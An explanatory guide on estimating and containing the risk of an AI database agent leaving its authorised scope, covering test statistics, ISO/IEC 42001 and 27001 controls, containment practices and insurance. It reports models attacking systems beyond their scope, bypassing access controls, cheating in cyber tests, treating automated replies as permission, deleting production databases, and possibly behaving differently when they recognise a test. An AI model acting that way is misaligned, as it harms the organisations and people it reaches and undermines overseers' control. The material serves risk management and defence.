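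The classifiers were off in this test too. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra had received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

Applying 29.2% to the payments company's 20,000 tasks would give 5,840 attempts a year, or 16 a day. That figure is implausible for an agent that rebuilds indexes, has no internet access and has never been given a nearly impossible hacking challenge. The rate applies to one model with a particular task, instructions and safeguards, and the company's agent may share none of them.

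Rates in ordinary work are far lower. OpenAI also simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 of its internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra, about 1 in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's rate for Astra is more than 450 times as high, and in its test Astra did worse than Sol. OpenAI cites the simulation to support its claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results may well be correct, because a model can be more careful in everyday work and still go further when given a hard target to attack.

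In one of the flagged cases, Astra bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in a database, which closely resembles entry 14. At a rate of 1 in 1,600, the payments company's agent would make 12 or 13 attempts a year, and the expected annual loss would be about $2.1 million. This estimate may be no better than the company's own, because coding gives an agent more ways to go wrong than index maintenance does, and a flagged case may not involve leaving the authorised scope. But it does suggest that the range should include 1 in 1,000.

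The company cannot use the next model's capability to predict how often it will cheat. AISI measured how often models cheated unprompted in its cyber tests, and The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and attributed much of the difference to training.

The company can still learn from how the agents misbehaved. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval. Paul Reeve's database team could check this afternoon whether any of its own systems send the agent similar replies.

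### What clean tests prove

Suppose Reeve's team runs a new version of the agent through 300 test tasks and it never tries to leave its scope. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate limit.

In production, a rate of 1% would mean 200 attempts a year and, with the company's other inputs unchanged, an expected annual loss of $34 million. To support a rate of 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 clean runs, more than the live agent does in a year. The test is also a poor way to distinguish good agents from bad ones. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass it 97% of the time, and one with a rate ten times higher would still pass 74% of the time.

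This assumes the runs are independent. If the team repeats 30 tasks ten times each and the agent does much the same thing every time, the evidence is closer to 30 runs than 300, and the limit rises to about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in live work. AISI considers this the main limitation of its Astra results, because the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. An agent that recognises a test might behave better than it would in live work, or worse because nothing seems real. The Claude models that attacked three real organisations in Anthropic's tests had assumed they were still in a simulation.

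More runs would not solve this, because 30,000 runs of a test the agent recognises only show how it behaves in tests it recognises. Reeve's team can make its tests more realistic by using old task requests and the same tools and permissions as production. The customer records would still be invented, because the copy of live data in the test environment is already a weakness listed in entry 14. The team could also plant a fake administrator password in a live maintenance script and check whether the agent ever tries to use it.

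### Why incident counts are not rates

Public databases of AI incidents count reported failures but not how much agents are used, so they can't establish likelihood on their own. Suppose reported agent failures rise from 20 to 60 in a year while the number of tasks agents perform rises sixfold. The number of reported failures per task has halved, even though the total has tripled. Almost nobody outside the AI companies knows how many tasks agents perform, so outsiders generally can't tell whether the failure rate is rising or falling.

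The databases also differ in what they count. AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists AISI's July event as one incident with four reports, whereas AISI counted ten runs and 19 actions. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of incidents and hazards, describes a model launch. A launch may be a hazard, but anyone who estimated how often agents fail by adding up the monitor's entries would count it as a failure.

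Many failures never reach an incident database, because the operator keeps quiet or the victim never finds out. Public incidents are therefore more useful for finding scenarios and estimating losses than for estimating likelihood. The company should still expect published cases to be worse than average, since small failures that engineers fix quickly seldom make the news.

### When to use numbers

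The best argument for numbers is that anyone who doubts the result can see which input to dispute. Estimates can be useful even without good data. Quinn and colleagues quote IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, which states that the discipline of calculating can improve people's understanding even when the result is uncertain. They also quote the Open Group, the standards body behind Open FAIR, which points out that it is valuable to know a roll of the dice has a 1-in-36 chance, even though nobody can predict the roll.

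Research on agents is still unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds a lack of stable scientific consensus about managing the risks of the most advanced AI systems. A loss estimate of $340,000 looks as if somebody measured it, and a board member who sees it on a slide will probably forget that the plausible range runs from $34,000 to $3.4 million. A manager who wants to keep an agent can also halve the estimate by changing the attempt rate to 1 in 20,000, and nobody can prove the new rate wrong.

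I don't think a risk committee should count that last point against numerical estimates in particular, because the same manager could change a score from 3 to 2 and leave even less of a trace.

A more serious limitation is that the dollar figure covers only the company's own losses, so the company keeps its rating for harm to outsiders alongside that figure.

A sensible rule is to work out the expected annual loss at both ends of the most uncertain input's range, and to refine the estimate only if the decision would change between them. If the company had to choose between working on entry 14 and on a flood risk with an expected annual loss of $10,000, entry 14 would come first even at its low estimate of $34,000, so further estimation would be pointless. Against a fraud risk that costs $500,000 a year, the choice depends on the attempt rate, so it is worth searching the logs first. If the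 attempt rate is still unclear after that, the company shouldn't choose by average loss. It should ask which risk's bad year it could least afford, and use the ratings to check that it has not overlooked harm to other people.

Denise Hall adds "18% a year" to the likelihood field and "$340,000 a year" to the exposure field, and leaves the ratings beside them. In the risk detail record, she enters the bad-year losses and the separate estimate for the cardholder table, along with the range and the source of each input. She writes "judgement, to be replaced with log data" next to the attempt rate.

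## How management-system standards treat containment controls

The payments company's estimate for entry 14 assumes that its safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts by the agent to leave its scope. Merchants and regulators may want proof of that, and many companies would offer them a certificate. For AI, this is usually under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. The standard sets out how an organisation must govern its AI systems. A company can meet it without isolating its agents or having any way to stop them, unless its own risk assessment shows that it needs these safeguards.

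### How such a standard works

A standard for fire doors specifies how many minutes a door must hold back a fire. A management-system standard for fire safety would instead require a company to assess its fire risks, decide whether it needs fire doors, record its reasons and check that the doors work. Two companies with very different doors could therefore hold the same certificate.

The mandatory clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 describe the process, and Annex A lists 38 controls (safeguards and procedures). A company assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs, and compares them with Annex A to check for omissions. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reasons for each inclusion or exclusion. If the company needs a control that Annex A lacks, it must add its own.

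An auditor from an independent certification body then checks that the process follows the clauses and that the company does what it says in its statement. (ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone.) Auditors work from samples and do not redo the risk assessment. They may challenge a weak reason for leaving a control out, but they can easily miss a risk that the company never wrote down.

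### Risk assessment, treatment and impact assessment

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is a reliable place to check the wording. It is India's national edition and adopts the international text without changes. A preview of the original, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), has the same numbering and wording for the clauses on risk.

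Clause 6.1.2 requires a risk assessment process that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. The company must assess the consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, estimate a realistic likelihood where it can, and compare the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk. Both the payments company's ratings and its dollar estimate would satisfy the clause, since the standard prescribes no method.

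The clause also ties the assessment to the company's AI objectives, because it covers risks that help or hinder them. If the payments company's only objective were to cut maintenance costs, a leak of card numbers might seem barely relevant. The company can fix this by adding a measurable objective, such as "the agent takes no action outside its authorised scope".

Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. The company chooses its responses, determines the controls they need, produces the statement of applicability and draws up a treatment plan. "Designated management" then has to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

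Clause 6.1.4 requires the company to assess what the agent's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies, and to consider the results in its risk assessment. This goes further than NIST's four-part description, which covers the organisation's own assets. An auditor could object if entry 14 had no row for cardholders and merchants.

Clauses 8.2 to 8.4 require the company to carry all this out at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. Clause 8.3 probably matters most for containment because it requires the company to verify that its treatment works and to revise the plan if it does not. An untested firewall rule would not satisfy that clause.

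*How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), from the certification body Schellman, describes how StackAware, a small company that uses OpenAI's models, assessed and treated its AI risks. StackAware adopted every Annex A control and added a policy that invites ethical hackers to report flaws in confidence. It accepted the risk that its data could leak to other OpenAI customers because it was too small to negotiate a separate system. Its impact assessment also considered an estimate that training GPT-3 had evaporated 700,000 litres of fresh water. The impact-assessment clause is broad enough to encourage companies to consider such distant effects, but a company whose agent has access to its databases should spend at least as long assessing what the agent can reach.

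### The Annex A controls nearest to containment

| Control | What the company must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A.3.2 Roles and responsibilities | Define and allocate roles according to its needs | Who owns the risk and who can stop the agent |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Document its tests and the criteria for using them | Whether any test tries to get the agent past its limits |
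| A.6.2.5 Deployment | Document a plan and meet suitable requirements before deployment | What those requirements are |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Document what operation needs, including monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Whether monitoring looks for crossed limits or only for poor performance |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Decide when to keep logs, and keep them at least while the system is in use | Whether the agent can alter them, and whether to log test runs |
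| A.9.4 Intended use | Ensure that use of the system matches its intended uses and documentation | What the agent does unprompted |
| A.10.2 Allocating responsibilities | Divide responsibilities among itself, suppliers, customers and others | Who checks the network limits before a contracted test |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Have a process to ensure that what it buys fits its approach to responsible AI | Whether the supplier must give notice of a new model |

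Much of this is documentation. *Implementation of 42001*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, notes that the life-cycle controls place requirements on the process but leave many details undefined. The payments company could meet A.6.2.4 by testing whether the agent's rebuilt indexes make searches faster, without ever testing whether the agent uses a stray password.

The control on incidents, A.8.4, has a similar gap. It requires a plan for communicating incidents to the system's users. The database agent's users are Paul Reeve's own team, so a company that read the control literally could meet it by telling only that team, which would already know. The guidance in Annex B also mentions notifying other interested parties, which would include merchants. A.8.3 is more useful because it requires a way for anyone affected to report harm, much like the address for incoming warnings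 that the payments company needs.

Summaries of the controls are often unreliable. Open Security Architecture's summary, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, lists A.4.5 as "AI system continuity and resilience", but in the standard itself A.4.5 requires a company to document its computing resources. The summary also describes A.2.4 as monitoring and review of AI systems, when the control is about reviewing the AI policy. A company that cited A.2.4 as its basis for monitoring an agent would have to explain the mismatch at its audit.

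### What ISO/IEC 42001 does not require

None of the 38 controls requires isolation or a means of stopping an agent. Annex B comes closer, suggesting that companies document a plan for failures, which can include returning to an earlier version or turning off features. It also suggests telling users how and when to override the system, and giving human reviewers authority to override its decisions. But an agent can delete a table before anyone reviews the decision, and turning off a feature may not interrupt a task in progress. Companies can also ignore the guidance in Annex B without giving a reason, whereas they must justify leaving out a control.

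Annex B's examples of AI-specific security threats are data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), model stealing and model inversion (extracting training data from a model). All three are attacks on the model, which suggests that the annex was written with such attacks in mind. The list is open-ended, so a company may add the threat of an agent attacking something else, but it has to identify that threat itself.

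ISO/IEC 42001 does not use the term "risk owner" either. It requires top management to assign responsibility for relevant roles, and Annex B lists risk management, security and human oversight among the areas that may need a role. A company could therefore meet the standard with a department listed as the owner in its risk register. Naming Janet Doyle in entry 14 goes beyond what the standard requires.

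### What ISO/IEC 27001 adds

ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, is older and much more common than ISO/IEC 42001. It works the same way, with a risk assessment, a statement of applicability and an Annex A of controls (93 in the 2022 edition). Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it requires the company to identify risk owners, who must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

| Need | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
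|---|---|---|
| Named risk owner | Not required | Clause 6.1.2 |
| Narrow permissions | No specific control | 5.18 access rights, 8.2 privileged access rights |
| Network isolation | No specific control | 8.22 segregation of networks |
| Separate test environment | No specific control | 8.31 separation of development, test and production environments |
| Protection of test data | No specific control | 8.33 test information |
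| Protected logs | A.6.2.8 requires logs but not their protection | 8.15 logging |
| Way to stop an agent | Annex B guidance only | No specific control; 5.26 covers incident response |
| Assessment of harm to society | Clause 6.1.4 | No equivalent |

A company that runs agents would benefit from using both. The three weaknesses in entry 14 (broad access rights, exposed passwords, and live data in a poorly monitored test environment) are ordinary information security problems, and ISO/IEC 27001 has controls for each.

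A company can leave out ISO/IEC 27001 controls if it justifies the omission, and the controls were designed mainly for people and conventional software. The network segregation control, for example, calls for separating groups of users, services and systems. A company could satisfy the auditor by separating its offices from its production systems, yet leave the agent free to move anywhere inside production.

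An existing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate may not cover the agent. The certification body BSI advises that a company's ISO/IEC 27001 scope does not automatically extend to AI governance, so ISO/IEC 42001 needs its own scope statement. If the payments company already has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for card processing, Denise Hall should check whether it includes the environment where Reeve's team tests new versions of the agent.

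### Guidance on risk, control and deactivation

Some standards offer advice and do not lead to a certificate. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, recommends identifying people with the accountability and authority to manage risk, and calls them risk owners. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the ISO 31000 approach to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for help deciding how much risk to take and for a fuller list of AI risk sources.

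ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, is the most relevant to stopping an agent. It covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including whether an operator can observe a system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, and what resources that transfer takes. The payments company could use these ideas to test its claim that it can stop the agent. For example, it could measure how long the engineer on duty takes to disable the agent's account, and check what state a half-finished table change is left in.

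NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework is more direct. Under its outcome Manage 2.4, an organisation has mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and people know who is responsible for doing so. This is close to what entry 14 needs. An organisation can adopt the wording as its own control and include it in its statement of applicability.

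Crosswalks, the tables that match one framework to another, need care. A NIST crosswalk to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs the NIST framework's outcome on safe decommissioning with B.6.2.6, the guidance on operation and monitoring. In the published standard, B.6.2.6 covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support but does not mention decommissioning. Someone relying on the crosswalk could believe that an ISO certificate covers the retirement of old agents.

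In August 2025, NIST also proposed a more specific set of control overlays for AI, including separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay selects and adapts controls from NIST's security catalogue for a particular situation. The catalogue already contains controls on least privilege and on protecting network boundaries, so an overlay for agents could give the payments company a list to work from, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves it to write its own. NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI followed in December 2025. *When AI Agents Misbehave*, a note by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that NIST acknowledged gaps in the profile's treatment of agents and asked for comments on them.

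### Standards for agents and for the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. No control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 uses the term "AI agent". In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners still described the relevant standards as immature and listed this as one of the factors that make agents riskier to run.

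A new ISO/IEC draft, 24970, could help with logging. It specifies what AI systems should log and which events should trigger an entry, such as software errors, and it covers tracing events and decisions across a system's components. The payments company would need such records to count the agent's attempts to leave its scope, which is the most uncertain input in its loss estimate.

The draft is also a candidate European standard. The European standards bodies are preparing standards to support the EU AI Act, which places duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard too, as its Slovenian edition shows (SIST, *Information technology*, 2026). However, adoption as a European standard does not by itself create that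 presumption.

The Act also measures risk differently from a company's register. Its risk management rules concern health, safety and fundamental rights, so the $340,000 in entry 14 would be irrelevant to them, but the harm to cardholders might be relevant. The Act explicitly requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An agent that rebuilds database indexes probably falls outside the high-risk categories, but the payments company could still adopt the requirement. The safe state matters because an agent that halts halfway through restructuring a table may leave merchants unable to take payments.

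### The cyber agencies' containment practices

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies covers most of what the ISO standards leave out. It recommends isolating agents and segmenting the network so that a failure cannot spread, and placing high-risk agents in separate domains where they cannot write to the logs. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity in a trusted register, and systems should refuse any agent not listed there. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and their credentials should last only as long as the job. Such short-lived credentials would deal with the administrator passwords in the payments company's old scripts better than a yearly search for them.

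To stop an agent, the agencies recommend live monitoring with the ability to interrupt a task, and rules that automatically restrict the agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They say an agent that is unsure should stop by default and refer the matter to a person. They also recommend being able to return to an earlier version known to behave well.

Human approval should come before actions where a mistake would be serious, such as system resets, connections out of the network and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval, never the agent. The agencies would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have saved the firewall logs in their insider scenario.

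They advise organisations to regularly test whether an agent can get past its barriers, monitors and approval steps, and to use the results to improve those safeguards. This is the closest any of these documents comes to the test Reeve's team needs.

The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and having agents validate one another's outputs. This advice looks weaker, because Reid and colleagues found that agents built on the same model share blind spots. The payments company should treat such checks as an extra and not rely on them in its estimate. The guidance also does not estimate how much any practice reduces risk, so it can help the company choose safeguards but cannot supply the percentages in the event tree.

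Companies cannot be certified for following this guidance, but they can add a practice from it to their statement of applicability as an additional control. An auditor will then check it like any other control.

### Network isolation from entry to evidence

The payments company has to link the risk in its register to a safeguard, and the safeguard to evidence that it works. These are the links for network isolation.

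| Step | What the company records |
|---|---|
| Risk | Items 61a and 61b: the agent connects to systems outside its scope, unprompted or under an outsider's manipulation |
| Requirement | The agent can reach only the databases and the supplier's model, in production and in testing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No matching control in Annex A, so the company adds its own under clause 6.1.3 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 8.22 segregation of networks; 8.31 separation of environments |
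| Safeguard | Firewall rules that block every other address and report each attempt |
| Control owner | Colin Marsh |
| Evidence | The approved rules, the log of blocked attempts, and connection tests in both environments |

The requirement has to make a permanent exception for the supplier, because the model runs on the supplier's computers. The agent could send cardholder data over that connection without breaking a firewall rule, so Marsh's team needs to inspect what passes along it as well as block other routes. Isolation also cannot stop the agent from reading the cardholder table, which is inside the database network. This is one reason the company assumes in its estimate that the network limits miss 40% of the attempts that get past the permissions.

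Auditors could accept quite weak evidence of containment. A diagram shows only the intended design, and a printout of the firewall rules shows only the settings on the day it was printed. A connection test is stronger evidence. Marsh's team logs in to the machine that runs the agent, tries to reach a list of forbidden addresses, and records what happens. Trying to open an outside website before each run would probably have revealed the configuration error in Anthropic's tests.

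Cuneo and colleagues offer a good way to record the result. Their method requires each test to have a stated claim, a method, a pass mark and the version tested. It also requires the company to specify how each safeguard behaves when it fails, such as whether a firewall that crashes blocks everything or lets everything through. The company then gives the safeguard one of four grades: sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. They warn that owning an evaluation tool does not show that a particular agent has passed its evaluations, and the same goes for owning a firewall. Their method is untested outside a fictional bank, but the grades need little proof to be useful, because people who cannot show that a safeguard works can record "not yet demonstrated" instead of answering "yes".

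Hall adds the grades to the risk detail record:

| Safeguard | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation, production | Sufficient | Every forbidden connection failed when Marsh's team tested the current version |
| Network isolation, testing | Not yet demonstrated | The rules exist, but nobody has tried to get past them |
| Permissions | Partially sufficient | The agent cannot read cardholder data with its own account, but it can delete tables |
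| Stopping the agent | Not yet demonstrated | The engineer on duty can disable the account, but has never done so during a task |
| Backups | Sufficient | Gail Tranter restored a sample without the agent |

She also lists the two isolation rows and the means of stopping the agent in the statement of applicability, as controls the company has added to Annex A.

### What a certificate shows

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had received accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has listed the company under the standard since October 2025. Certificates normally last three years, subject to yearly checks, so this one was probably in force from April to July 2026, while the incidents in Anthropic's tests went unnoticed.

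Under clause 4.3, a company sets the boundaries of its own management system, so what the certificate covered depends on the boundaries Anthropic chose. If they included only the products it sells, the certificate did not cover its cybersecurity tests. If they also included testing, a certified process failed for three months to detect that agents could reach the internet. Either way, an outsider could not have inferred from the certificate that the test environments were isolated.

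This single case does not show that certification is useless. Other developers also had incidents in 2026. Finding out whether certification makes incidents less likely would require comparing certified and uncertified developers, accounting for the scope of each certificate and the number of tests each developer ran. Even then, developers that search their own records thoroughly would look worse than those that do not, because they would find more of their incidents.

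Supporters of ISO/IEC 42001 can fairly say that critics expect the wrong thing from it. The standard has to suit hospitals, recruitment agencies and speech transcription companies, most of which have no agent to isolate. A fixed list of containment measures would be useless to them and soon out of date for everyone else. BSI concedes that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation, but argues that it provides the foundation most regulations expect, including documented risk assessments, defined controls and human oversight. Schellman similarly argues that customers need some reason to trust a company's AI systems and that a sound risk process provides one. Both firms sell certification, but that does not make their argument wrong.

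The standard also requires more than its list of controls suggests. If a company records a risk like entry 14 and concludes that the risk calls for isolation, clause 6.1.3 makes isolation a necessary control. The company must then implement it and monitor whether it works. If the control fails, clause 10.2 requires the company to find the cause and check whether similar failures exist elsewhere. Anthropic did a similar check of its own test runs in July, although it was responding to OpenAI's incident.

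That defence works for companies that have put the risk in their register. It does little for a company that has never considered what its agents might reach, because its statement of applicability can be complete and well argued without mentioning containment. The company also pays the auditor, who has limited time and no particular reason to look for an extra risk. The certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company follows its own process, but the value of following that process depends largely on the quality of the register.

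If the payments company's model supplier has a certificate, Hall should first ask for the scope statement and look for the words "development" and "testing". She should then ask for the statement of applicability and check whether the supplier has added any controls on isolation or on stopping an agent. The supplier may refuse, because the standard requires it to share its controls with interested parties only "as appropriate". In that case, she can ask for the date and result of its last network isolation test, and record a refusal as a gap alongside the missing contract terms.

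## Deciding on a response and reporting it upward

Entry 14 has a rating of 9 and an expected annual loss of $340,000, but nobody has decided how to respond to the risk. The payments company can reduce, transfer, avoid or accept it, or combine these responses. NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) compares combining responses to wearing a seat belt and also buying car insurance. The company eventually uses all four, but spends most of its money on reducing the risk.

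### Reducing the risk

Irene Foss and Colin Marsh, who own the controls on permissions and network limits, propose changes that would cost $150,000 a year. Foss would remove the old administrator passwords, limit the agent to one table at a time, and make it change tables through a tool that won't delete them. Marsh would inspect the agent's traffic to the model supplier and tighten isolation in both environments.

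They expect the permissions to let through 20% of attempts to leave the agent's scope, down from 50%, and the network limits to miss 20% of those, down from 40%. People would still fail to stop half of the attempts that get past both, so 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2% of attempts would succeed. Each successful attempt should also cost less, because the agent could reach fewer records. The new low, most likely and high loss estimates are $100,000, $500,000 and $2 million.

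| | Today | After the response |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 2 |
| Attempts that get through | 10% | 2% |
| Occurrences a year | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Chance of at least one in a year | 18% | 4% |
| Average loss per occurrence | $1.7 million | $683,000 |
| Expected annual loss | $340,000 | $27,000 |
| Rating (likelihood × impact) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The package would save about $313,000 a year for $150,000, a net gain of $163,000. This estimate depends on the attempt rate, which the company hardly knows. At the low end of the range (1 in 100,000 tasks), the package would save only $31,000, less than it costs. At the high end (1 in 1,000), it would save $3.1 million. The package breaks even at just under one attempt a year, so Janet Doyle, the risk owner, only has to decide whether the agent is likely to try to leave its scope at least about once a year.

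A package of measures can be worth its cost even if one of them isn't. Suppose the one-table limit is what makes the losses smaller, and it costs $60,000 of the $150,000. The other measures would save $272,000 for $90,000. Adding the limit would save another $41,000, so it isn't worth buying if only the company's own losses count. Doyle keeps it because a leak would expose fewer people, which the dollar figure leaves out.

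The entry should include both the expected annual loss, which falls by 92%, and the rating, which falls only from 9 to 6. The likelihood drops by one band, but the impact stays at 3 because the average loss is still over $500,000, and a leak of several thousand people's data would rate 3 for harm to outsiders even if it cost the company nothing. A committee that saw only the ratings might think the $150,000 had achieved very little, while one that saw only the dollar figures might overlook that any occurrence could still be serious for cardholders.

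### Proof before a lower score

The 6 and the $27,000 are still forecasts, so Denise Hall, the risk manager, enters them in the detail record as expected results and leaves the boxes for measured results empty. The register continues to show a current score of 9, because even a planned and funded safeguard doesn't count towards the residual score until somebody has tested it.

NIST recommends that a competent assessor confirm that controls work as intended. It also advises private companies to record a risk as "accepted" while its mitigation is only planned. That label is accurate even with a $150,000 programme planned, because the company carries the whole risk until the work is done.

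Someone from outside Foss's and Marsh's teams therefore runs the test of 100 out-of-scope attempts on a copy of the system. If two succeed, the true share is probably between 0.2% and 7%, so the test cannot show that it is exactly 2%. Even at 7%, the expected annual loss would be about $96,000 and the package would still pay for itself. The result would also be strong evidence that the safeguards had improved, because if the true share were still 10%, two or fewer successes would occur only about once in 500 tests.

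The tester also checks that the agent's account opens only one table per task, because the lower loss estimates depend on that. If the check fails, Hall can record the better likelihood but has to keep the old loss estimates.

### Transferring the cost

Insurance is most useful for losses that are rare and too large for the company to bear. The relevant limit is risk capacity, the most risk an organisation can endure, which is much higher than its appetite or tolerance. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) suggests that private companies use risk capacity to decide whether cyber insurance is appropriate and how much risk to transfer.

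Once the new safeguards work, insurance would be poor value for a typical occurrence of entry 14. If the policy paid only for losses above $500,000, the insurer would pay at most $1.5 million per occurrence. At 0.04 occurrences a year, that averages at most $60,000 a year. The company mainly needs cover for a leak of the whole cardholder table, which could cost more than $50 million.

One of NIST's examples compares insurance with prevention. A company has a 10% chance each year of losing $1.5 million to a natural disaster that cuts its communications, so its expected annual loss is $150,000. Insurance would also cost $150,000 a year and would not cover the damage to the company's reputation. Burying the cables would cost $250,000 once, and if that removed the risk, it would pay for itself in 20 months.

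It is also unclear whether an insurance policy would pay at all for a loss caused by an agent. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The backups were also lost, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token with too many permissions, and Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that there was no attack or malware.

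Most cyber policies assume that a security event, such as unauthorised access, causes the loss. In Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), the head of Armilla AI, an insurer that specialises in AI, says that cyber policies will cover some losses caused by agents, but that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials. Entry 14 includes both kinds of case, because an outsider could manipulate the agent into exporting records, or the agent could use rights the company gave it to delete a table unprompted.

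Insurers have not settled on one approach to AI. Claims Journal reports that they are mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to it, and QBE treats AI as amplifying cyber risk. But if an agent working as designed makes a costly decision, some insurers may classify that as a non-cyber event. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), insurers have also begun to add exclusions and lower limits for AI losses in cyber, professional indemnity and directors' policies.

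Exclusions go further in other types of insurance. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three standard exclusions for general liability policies, which remove cover for various injuries and damage arising from generative AI. (They come from the Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the ISO that writes standards.) Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance* describes an exclusion by the insurer Berkley that applies to almost any dependence on AI. It has appeared in directors', professional and crime cover, among others, though the specialist quoted in the article says companies need not panic about their cyber policies. The law firm Fenwick warns of gaps between policies as each type of insurance narrows its cover separately.

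Harm to other companies is harder still to insure. Suppose the payments company's agent breaks into a merchant's server. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that the merchant's cyber policy may well pay the merchant, because typical wordings cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The payments company's own cyber policy would not automatically cover its liability. It might if it insured "system failure" and the event met the policy's definition, but that could be hard to establish if the agent was acting outside the company's systems. Professional liability cover generally requires someone to allege that the company did something wrong.

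Frances Webb, the general counsel, should ask the insurer in writing, before any loss occurs, which of these cases it would pay for. She could describe a database table that the agent deleted using its own access rights, card details sent to the model supplier, and a break-in at a merchant.

Specialist AI policies exist, but their limits are low. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which might not be enough for the cardholder leak even if the policy applied. Insurers often simulate how likely errors are before selling such a policy, so an applicant may at least get an outside test of its agent.

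An indemnity, a supplier's promise to pay for certain losses, has limits too. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* warns that responsibility fragments when a developer, an evaluation vendor and a customer each control part of a system. The payments company would have to show that the indemnity covers the loss. The contract may also cap the payment far below the loss. If one faulty model harmed many customers at once, the supplier would face all their claims together.

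Hall therefore does not lower the residual score to account for insurance or indemnities. She records what the company could recover from them on a separate line, with the conditions for recovery.

### Avoiding the risk

If the payments company strictly followed the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to use agents only for low-risk tasks, it would take its agent off the production databases. The risk would end, but somebody else would have to do its 20,000 tasks a year.

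The cost of the opportunity lost by avoiding a risk is easy to leave out. In NIST's example of avoidance, a manufacturer keeps its control systems off the internet to remove an expected annual loss of $370,000. The record lists the cost of this response as "none required", even though the manufacturer gives up remote support and maintenance. Elsewhere in the same report, NIST says a company should consider the cost of the lost opportunity.

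Avoidance can be partial. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes of little value. For example, a scheduled script can rebuild an index and won't search for passwords. If half of the agent's tasks were moved to scripts, the number of attempts might fall, though probably by less than half, because the agent is presumably least likely to stray on the most routine tasks.

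To avoid one part of the risk, Paul Reeve's team deletes the copy of live customer records from the test environment and uses invented records instead. Tests become slightly less realistic, but an agent that escapes its limits there can no longer expose a real customer's data. Doyle decides to keep the agent in production and records why she is departing from the agencies' advice.

A pause is a temporary form of avoidance, and both OpenAI and Anthropic used it in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

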